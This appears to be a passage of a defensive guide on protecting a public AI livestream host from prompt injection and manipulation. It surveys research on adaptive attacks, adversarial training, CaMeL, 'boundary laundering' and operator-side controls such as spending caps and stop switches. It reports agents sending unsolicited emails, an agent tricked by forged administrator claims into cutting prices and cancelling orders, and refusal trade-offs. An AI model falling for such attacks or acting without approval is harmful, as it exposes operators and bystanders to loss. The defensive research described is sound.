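DataFilter instead deletes the suspicious part and passes the rest to the main model. To build it, Yizhu Wang and colleagues took about 19,000 exercises, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to, and inserted an instruction from a different exercise into the text. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to copy out the text without the insertion. The filter reads the user's instruction along with the untrusted text, so it can judge what belongs there.

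Across three benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while usefulness fell by about 1%. It added less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 to each task.

### Attacks designed to beat the defence

Those results are for attacks that were not tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

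One of their programs used a language model to write injections, tried them on the defended agent, and had another model score the results. The first model then used the scores and the agent's replies to write better injections, for up to 800 tries. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The table shows AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The DataFilter figures come from its developers, who tested it against the same kind of attack.

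| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Marking untrusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor, a detector | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI, a detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 39% | 0% | 71% |
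| DataFilter | 76% | Not reported | 83% |

PIGuard resisted injections best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Some of the injections that got past DataFilter were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, which is hard for any filter to rule out.

People did even better than the program. In every one of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

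These attackers had advantages that a viewer doesn't have. The program received the detectors' confidence scores, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up most of what a livestream host receives.

Later work supports this conclusion. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker program that adapted over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that held used ordinary code to check each reply before sending it, a method better suited to catching leaked passwords than insults.

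### Training a model to rank instructions

Training on fixed attacks has the same weakness. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to ignore injections. In its developers' tests, 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it, but in Nasr and colleagues' tests, 96% of the adaptive attacks did.

A developer can instead generate new attacks during training, but the attacks have to stay varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that an attacker model trained against a small Qwen model came to rely on two templates. A model trained on that attacker's prompts may learn to resist little beyond those two templates.

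Google took this approach with Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called the company's most secure model family to date. According to IT Brief New Zealand, DeepMind's researchers trained Gemini on realistic injections from an automated attacker, and reported fewer successful attacks with little effect on ordinary tasks. Even so, Nasr and colleagues' program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario when the model had no other defence.

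OpenAI has tried to teach models the ranking of instructions more directly. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) wrote exercises in which a higher-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model writes the lower-ranking message and revises it based on whether the model in training breaks the rule. A short program checks the final reply, and the model in training earns a reward if it kept the rule.

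A model could pass many of these exercises by refusing whenever a password came up. In some exercises, therefore, the model is told that the password isn't confidential, and it fails if it refuses to reveal it. When the researchers left these exercises out, resistance rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after the training. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained one. Adding a second copy of the model to check each reply reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

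The training hardly affected scores in science and mathematics, but it made the model's ordinary answers slightly less appealing. They beat an older OpenAI model's answers 66% of the time, down from 71%. Repeating instructions or adding a reminder of the ranking helped the trained model less than it helped the original, and some of these additions made its performance worse.

### Training the attacker too

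Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker and several defenders at the same time. They rewarded the attacker when an injection worked, and a defender when it resisted and still completed its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods, which gave the defenders harder attacks to learn from. The team used multiple defenders because early experiments with only one often produced an attacker with a narrow set of tricks.

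OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 using attacks from GPT-Red, which took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In a test based on Gray Swan's competition, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's attacks. Its resistance was lower, from just over 50% to 89%, on some harder attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

This partly answers *The Attacker Moves Second*, which argued that image-recognition models had become meaningfully robust only when developers optimised attacks during training. Nasr also worked on both OpenAI papers.

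The strength of the attacker still matters a great deal. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 Argon with its external defences switched off. When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, Argon withstood 150 tries in all 100 scenarios. When another copy of Argon wrote them, it withstood 150 tries in 87 scenarios and the full 320 tries in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the full 320 tries in only 10 scenarios. The team didn't test Claude models, so these figures can't be compared with Anthropic's results for Opus 5.

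A weak attacker can make any defence look good. *RAISED* (2026) introduces another training method and tests it and other defences against an adaptive attack program, but in most cases the program never got the partial success it needed to improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and calls resistance to adaptive attacks an open question.

### Why a public agent is harder to train

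An email assistant can usually ignore any instruction it finds in an email. Yizhu Wang and colleagues accidentally built a filter that did nearly this when they trained an early version without showing it the user's request. It stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless text such as to-do list items. On a livestream, this filter would delete song requests and leave the host with almost nothing to answer.

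DataFilter keeps whatever supports the user's task. A livestream host has no single user with a task, so the operator would have to write a task for it, such as taking song requests and answering questions about the charity. The filter's developers tested it on assistants working for one user, so its accuracy with a crowd is unknown.

Ranking instructions suits a host better, because the model can follow a viewer's request within the operator's limits. Guo and colleagues define this precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the source ranked i-th. The model goes down the ranking and narrows the set at each step:

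Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the operator tells the host to be polite about other charities. If a viewer asks for a song, the allowed replies narrow to polite ones that include singing. No reply could both follow the operator's instruction and mock a rival charity, so the host ignores a viewer's request to do that.

This rule lets viewers have anything the operator hasn't ruled out. If the operator never thought to limit how long a game can last, the cooking game that crowded out the fundraising is allowed. A short rule to ignore instructions in emails covers cases nobody foresaw for an email assistant, but a host needs either an operator who foresees them or good judgement about what the operator would want.

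Training a model against obviously malicious requests may not teach it to judge whose instructions count. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker harmless goals, such as getting an agent to record a blood pressure reading while it was booking a tutor. They reasoned that a model may refuse a dangerous act because it recognises the danger, even if it can't tell whose instructions to follow. Most requests that waste a livestream host's time also look harmless, so this test may show a host's weaknesses better than tests with stolen passwords.

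### Pressure without a hidden command

A viewer can try to manipulate an agent without prompt injection, for example by asking twenty times, claiming to be the charity's director or offering $100. The operator can tell the model how to handle each case, but there is much less evidence on whether models follow such rules than on whether they resist injection.

A rule for repeated requests could let the host change its answer only if a viewer provides a new and relevant fact. A specific ban on mocking other charities should produce steadier refusals than a general instruction to be kind, because the model doesn't have to make a fresh judgement each time. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that training helps, since their human testers succeeded less often even though they kept revising their attacks. Wallace and colleagues also trained on conversations in which the attacker worked up to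 a harmful request over several turns.

Consistency training aims to make a model respond to a request the same way whether or not someone has added manipulative text to it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests this by training a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker adds text designed to hijack the model, so the test is only indirect evidence of whether the model would resist a viewer who simply keeps asking.

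Making a model refuse more firmly can also make it reject correct information, as telling models to distrust a majority did in the conformity experiments. An operator should therefore test the host with both a forbidden request repeated twenty times and a true correction that it wrongly rejected at first. The host should keep refusing the request but accept the correction.

Guo and colleagues found that their training improved resistance to fake system messages that gave the attacker authority. But GPT-Red fooled a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office by adding false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had practised on a simulation first, which few customers could do.

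The safest rule is for the model to treat every claim of identity in the chat as unproven, however official it looks. This barely inconveniences honest staff if they have a separate channel for giving orders. The model can still be polite to someone who claims to be the director and answer any question that an ordinary viewer could ask.

The rule for payments is that money may earn thanks or a faster reply but never changes what the host is allowed to do. The earlier experiments with promised money didn't test this rule, and the rules in Guo and colleagues' exercises don't involve payment. An operator can test the payment rule by sending the same forbidden request many times with no donation, with $5 and with $500. If the host agrees more often as the amount rises, the rule isn't working.

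The operator can also leave the donation amount out of the text the model reads when it decides whether to comply, and have the program thank the donor separately. The amount then can't directly influence the decision, though a donor can still mention it in the message.

### Can developers fix this in the model?

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, because models don't separate instructions from data. David C accepts that some defences make attacks harder, but warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. The warning extends to lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can always reword the attack. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may need to avoid using a language model for the task in question.

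People who build the models say similar things. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Kurakin and colleagues add that better models also make better attackers, and advise developers not to rely on training alone.

Wallace and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think defenders can use those better attackers too. They expect each stronger defender to help train a stronger attacker, whose attacks then help train the next defender. The results so far support them, since GPT-5.6 resisted indirect injection better than earlier OpenAI models in all their tests. But they also say that robustness "remains far from solved".

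The two sides disagree more about what would count as success than about current models. In computer security, a defence has to hold against the strongest attacker anyone can find, and no number of failed attacks can prove that it will. By that standard, training hasn't solved the problem and may never do so. But an operator may only need failures to be rare and to do little harm, and training can plausibly achieve that for a host that only talks and sings. Training is much less reassuring for an agent with a lot of money in its wallet, because attackers can keep trying and a single success could empty it.

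## What can the operator build around the model?

No model resists every attack, so an operator should expect a viewer to take control of the host's replies eventually. The software around the model then determines how much harm that viewer can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Ordinary code has to enforce this rule, because a limit that exists only in the system prompt stops working when an attack on the model succeeds.

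### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives operators a quick way to check a design. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- (A) it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- (B) it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- (C) it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Stealing private data requires all three properties, because the agent has to read the attacker's text, access the data and send it out. In Meta's example, the operator of an email assistant can block the theft by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by having a person check each outgoing message. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta says a person should approve its actions unless the operator has another reliable way to check them.

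A public agent always has property A. A livestream host also has C, because speaking to an audience is communication, so under the rule it can't also have B. The charity's host may talk to anyone as long as it can't reach the donor records, the bank account or the staff's email. A host that also controls a wallet has all three properties, so someone other than the model has to approve its payments.

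The rule does little about harmful speech. Meta writes that an injection would have no meaningful impact on an email assistant with only A and C, but a host with the same two properties can insult someone in front of thousands of viewers. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's replies and considers this a less serious outcome, but bad replies are the main risk for a host that only talks.

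### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to apply their principle. Each makes an agent less versatile but sets limits that don't depend entirely on the model's judgement.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What a stranger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get it to pick the wrong action |
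| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own item misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
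| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads untrusted text | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

Context minimisation would help a car dealer whose customers try to talk its agent into a discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database search, the program deletes the message, and the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

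In the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the closest case to a livestream host is a furniture shop's chatbot. One danger is a "screenshot attack", in which a customer gets the chatbot to say something funny or disparaging that damages the shop's reputation. A separate model that rejects off-topic messages helps only partly, because it judges each message as a whole and a customer can get a forbidden question through by adding one about sofas. A stricter design compares each message with a list of approved requests, but it also rejects honest customers' questions that nobody foresaw.

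### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose the charity's staff ask an agent each night to email a personal thank-you to everyone who donated. One model, the planner, sees only the staff's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the day's donations, has a second model draft a sentence about each donor's message, and emails that sentence to the donor. The second model reads the messages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program without showing the drafts to the planner.

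If a donor's message asks the agent to email the donor list to a stranger, the agent won't send it, because the program contains no such step and the message can't add one. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. A message can still corrupt the data the program handles, so CaMeL also labels each piece of data. The labels record where the data came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A rule can then use these labels to stop the program from sending one donor's details to another.

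CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of professional tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. In a separate benchmark with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-5.5 withstood every attack in that benchmark without CaMeL, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would help a strong model against better attacks.

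The few attacks that beat CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. In one case, the coordinating agent handled a poisoned website as data, but then copied the text into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner treated all of it as an order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Bankrbot made much the same mistake when it took Grok's translation for Grok's own order. So did Seymour Cash when Claudius passed on the forged board notes. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, which the receiving planner never sees. This stopped the remaining attacks but reduced usefulness in the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

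The loss of performance can be greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of CaMeL for these agents, which kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It was also vulnerable to an attack the researchers call branch steering, in which false information leads the agent down a path that the planner included for a legitimate reason. For example, if the plan includes closing a cookie notice, an advert containing a fake notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

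Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL also assumes that whoever makes the request is trustworthy. That is reasonable when staff ask for thank-you emails to be sent. On a livestream, the requests come from strangers, and an operator who shows them to the planner loses CaMeL's guarantee. The operator could instead treat every viewer's message as data, but then the planner would have to prepare every kind of response before reading any of the chat, and the host could only choose among those.

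### Keeping strangers' words out of the host's mouth

A hostile message can still make CaMeL's second model draft an insult, and the program will email it as planned. Tallam and Miller suggest having another model check everything the agent is about to say. They note that such models score over 90% on a general test of how sentences relate to each other, but this is weak evidence that they would catch an insult.

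The operator can also control how much of a viewer's message reaches the model that speaks. Prewritten replies are safest, but they make the host dull. Passing on only a label and a few checked details allows more varied replies. For a birthday greeting, the program could check the viewer's first name against a list, then pass on the name and the label "birthday". The model would write a fresh greeting without reading the message.

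If the host has to read a full message and answer it in its own words, the operator depends on checks on the finished reply. The operator could let the host do this for chat messages that a moderator has picked, and use labels for paid requests, which come with more pressure to comply.

### Handling paid requests

A host with a paying audience needs further controls, mostly borrowed from shops, banks and broadcasters. Their effect on AI hosts is largely unmeasured, so the argument for using them is based on how they work.

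A fixed menu lets the operator decide what is for sale before anyone offers money. Platforms already sell safe items such as stickers. Cyrek and Popiolek point out that a platform's own stickers automatically comply with its rules, while text and sounds from donors may not. They note that donors who record their own alert sounds can get a channel banned.

The program should accept payment confirmations only from the payment processor, never from a message. Each payment gets a reference number, which the program accepts only once, so nobody can claim two songs for one donation. The host then doesn't have to judge whether viewers who say they paid are telling the truth.

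The operator should limit requests per payment card where possible, because donors can change their names for free. The operator can cap the number of requests without capping gifts. A limit per topic also catches people who use several cards, but it should apply only to topics the operator has refused. Otherwise, a group could use up the limit on an innocent topic and stop everyone else from raising it.

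The program should store each refusal by topic and apply it to every account, so that a donor can't get another chance to persuade the host by changing names. A moderator needs to be able to reverse a refusal, since some will be mistakes.

A broadcast delay lets a moderator stop a bad reply before viewers hear it. The delay has to be long enough for the moderator to hear the words, decide and press a button. Fifteen seconds might be enough for a short insult, but not for a story that turns nasty at the end.

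### Protecting money and memory

The wallet or payment service should enforce spending caps, so that nothing the model writes can raise them. A cap of $50 a day limits the loss to $350 if nobody notices a problem for a week.

Larger payments need confirmation through a second channel, such as an app on a staff member's phone that shows the exact amount and recipient. An order from the right account isn't enough, because a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026). People who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without reading them, so Tallam and Miller would reserve the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the organisation.

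Unsolicited gifts should go to a separate address that the agent can't spend from, and staff should decide whether to accept them. Otherwise a token from a stranger can expand the agent's powers, as the membership in Grok's wallet did. The program should also keep any text attached to a gift out of the agent's context until staff accept the gift.

Operators should store each person's memories under their account number, since anyone can copy a display name. Only staff should be able to add to the memory that the agent uses with everyone. This would have stopped the attack on ElizaOS, in which one person's message redirected another person's payment.

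Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. In *Deliverance AI’s CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking* (Constantin, 2026), the chief executive of Deliverance AI, which sells such controls to banks, says its customers can stop one run, one agent or every agent. Its system also blocks requests by default when a safety check is down. A livestream's stop switch should cut the sound, freeze outgoing payments and close the donation page, so that viewers don't keep paying for songs that won't be performed.

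### Twenty donations, one forbidden request

Suppose the charity's host receives twenty $5 donations in half an hour, all meant to make it mock a rival charity. They come under eleven names but from only four cards. The donation page lets donors request a song from a list, a birthday greeting, or an answer to a question about the charity, or give without a request. It says the host does nothing else for money and takes up to three requests per card each evening.

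The program waits for the processor to confirm each payment. It then shows an alert with the amount and the word "supporter", leaving out the donor's typed name and message. A small model without tools reads the message by itself and returns two labels, one for the menu item and one for the topic. It can also label a request "off menu". The program acts on the labels, and the host never receives the original message.

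| Donations | What the donor tries | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Plain requests to mock the rival, from three cards | Refuses the first, records the topic, and gives the rest the same answer |
| 10 | A song request with insulting words, from the fourth card | Has the host sing an ordinary song from the list |
| 11 | A question about which charities waste money, from the fourth card | Asks the host for an answer about charity spending, finds the rival's name in the draft, and uses a prepared answer instead |
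| 12 | Another plain request, from the fourth card | Refuses again |
| 13–20 | More requests, from all four cards | Doesn't read them, because each card has used its three requests |

The small model will sometimes choose the wrong label. If it has an independent 2% chance of mislabeling each attempt, the chance of at least one error in twenty attempts is 33%. If it mistakes an insult for a song request, the donor only gets a song. Questions are riskier because the host answers them in its own words. If the eleventh answer had hinted at the rival without naming it, the check might have missed it, leaving only the delay and the moderator to stop it.

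The first donor to be refused reads this on the donation page and in an email:

> Thank you. Our host doesn't comment on other charities. We're holding your $5. You can make it a gift within seven days, or we'll return it to your card.

Later donors with the same request get the same notice. The notice states the charity's rule, because an honest donor deserves a reason, but doesn't reveal which words led to the refusal. Donors 13 to 20 learn that their card has reached its limit and get the same choice about their money. The host doesn't mention any of this on air, so the refused donors get no attention from it.

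The charity keeps the $10 for the song and the answer, and holds the other $90. If the donors turn three of the held payments into gifts, the charity returns the remaining $75. If the processor charges 45 cents per donation and doesn't refund its fees, the twenty donations cost $9 in fees, leaving the charity with $16.

The program leaves held money out of the fundraising total, so the host can't get closer to its target by agreeing to a forbidden request. Refunds make failed attempts almost free for the attacker, so the operator has to rely on the limit on requests, rather than a price, to curb them. Keeping the money would be a stronger deterrent, but the charity would profit from requests it had rejected, and donors might dispute the payments. Refunds should go only to the original card, since someone using a stolen card could otherwise turn the donation into cash. The host has no tool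 for issuing refunds, so nobody can persuade it to issue one.

The moderator gets one summary with the topic, the number of requests and the number of cards, instead of twenty alerts. If similar questions had come from twenty cards, the moderator might conclude that viewers really did want to know how the charities compared, and write an answer for the host to use.

### What this design costs

Moderators are probably the largest expense. At $20 an hour, the $510 that the AI Village agents raised in 2026 would pay for about 25 hours of moderation, or roughly six of the four-hour daily sessions that Tekofsky describes.

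A 15-second delay hardly affects a song, but it makes quick exchanges with viewers awkward. The menu limits spontaneity more. Neuro-sama's fans value unpredictability and pay to influence the show, and a host restricted to a menu would turn down many of their harmless ideas and refuse a devoted fan who wanted a fourth song.

If the program wrongly holds 2% of 400 legitimate requests, eight donors will have to confirm a gift they thought they had already made, and some won't bother. The charity also loses money from people who would have paid only for something not on the menu.

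A small charity can start by checking payments with the processor, capping spending and denying the host access to donor records. These measures cost little and barely change the show. If the charity has no moderator, it can limit paid requests to songs and greetings, because only open-ended answers really need one. An entertainer with a large audience has more reason to pay for moderators and let the host talk freely.

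### Asking before contacting strangers

Operators also need to protect other people from their agents. On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village agents were told to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and sent him a long thank-you note that made him furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) traces the message through the Village's records. Agents there had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors, and many went to invented addresses.

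Willison objected mainly to the lack of human review. The organisers responded by telling the agents, in their prompt, not to send unsolicited emails. Willison first thought disabling their email accounts would be better, then realised that agents with a web browser could open new ones. An operator who gives an agent that much freedom has to rely partly on instructions.

The rule was still in force during the 2026 fundraiser. According to a post by one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, the rule also covered websites that hadn't expressed interest in posts from the agents. Gemini cancelled a campaign on IndieHackers, a forum for small businesses, and treated the technology forum Hacker News as off limits.

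The organisers then added a tool called "request_approval_for_unsolicited_outreach". Agents used it to propose a message or post, then waited for a human to decide. AI Digest records that a fault lost the first requests and that the organisers took a day to fix it. The campaign probably lost some donors because approvals were slow. The tool doesn't seem to have blocked agents from posting without permission.

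The agents had no such freedom with the donations. In a later post under the name gemini-3-1-pro, the same agent explained that all the money went to the charity through outside donation services and that the agents never touched it. So anyone who manipulated an agent could waste its time or embarrass the Village, but couldn't get it to hand over donations.

Willison (2026) made a similar argument about Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café. Mona had sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes, and Willison thinks operators should stay involved whenever an agent's actions affect other people. This would also limit what a stranger could do by manipulating the agent, but someone would have to read every request.

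### Who is responsible when the controls fail?

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

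In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Nobody had manipulated Air Canada's chatbot, but the same test gives some idea of how a tribunal might treat a manipulated agent. A customer who tricks a dealer's agent into offering a car for a dollar can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the offer. An honest viewer might have a better claim if someone else manipulated an AI host into promising that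 a sponsor would double every donation. The operator's precautions would also matter, because negligence depends on whether it took reasonable care.

In the Air Canada ruling, Rivers found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, and a small-claims decision has limited weight as a precedent. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* therefore goes too far in saying that the ruling established companies' liability for whatever their AI systems say on their behalf. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicts that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from small-claims courts. PYMNTS describes a 2025 incident at the coding company Cursor as the next test, but that incident wasn't a court ruling. A support bot mistakenly told a customer about a nonexistent limit of one device per subscription.

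*Moffatt* concerned a customer who had relied on false information, so it doesn't settle who is liable when a host insults or defames someone. It does suggest that a correct notice elsewhere on the page may not protect an operator whose host says something different. The charity's host should therefore never explain refunds or promise matching donations in its own words. The program can show viewers the charity's approved text instead.
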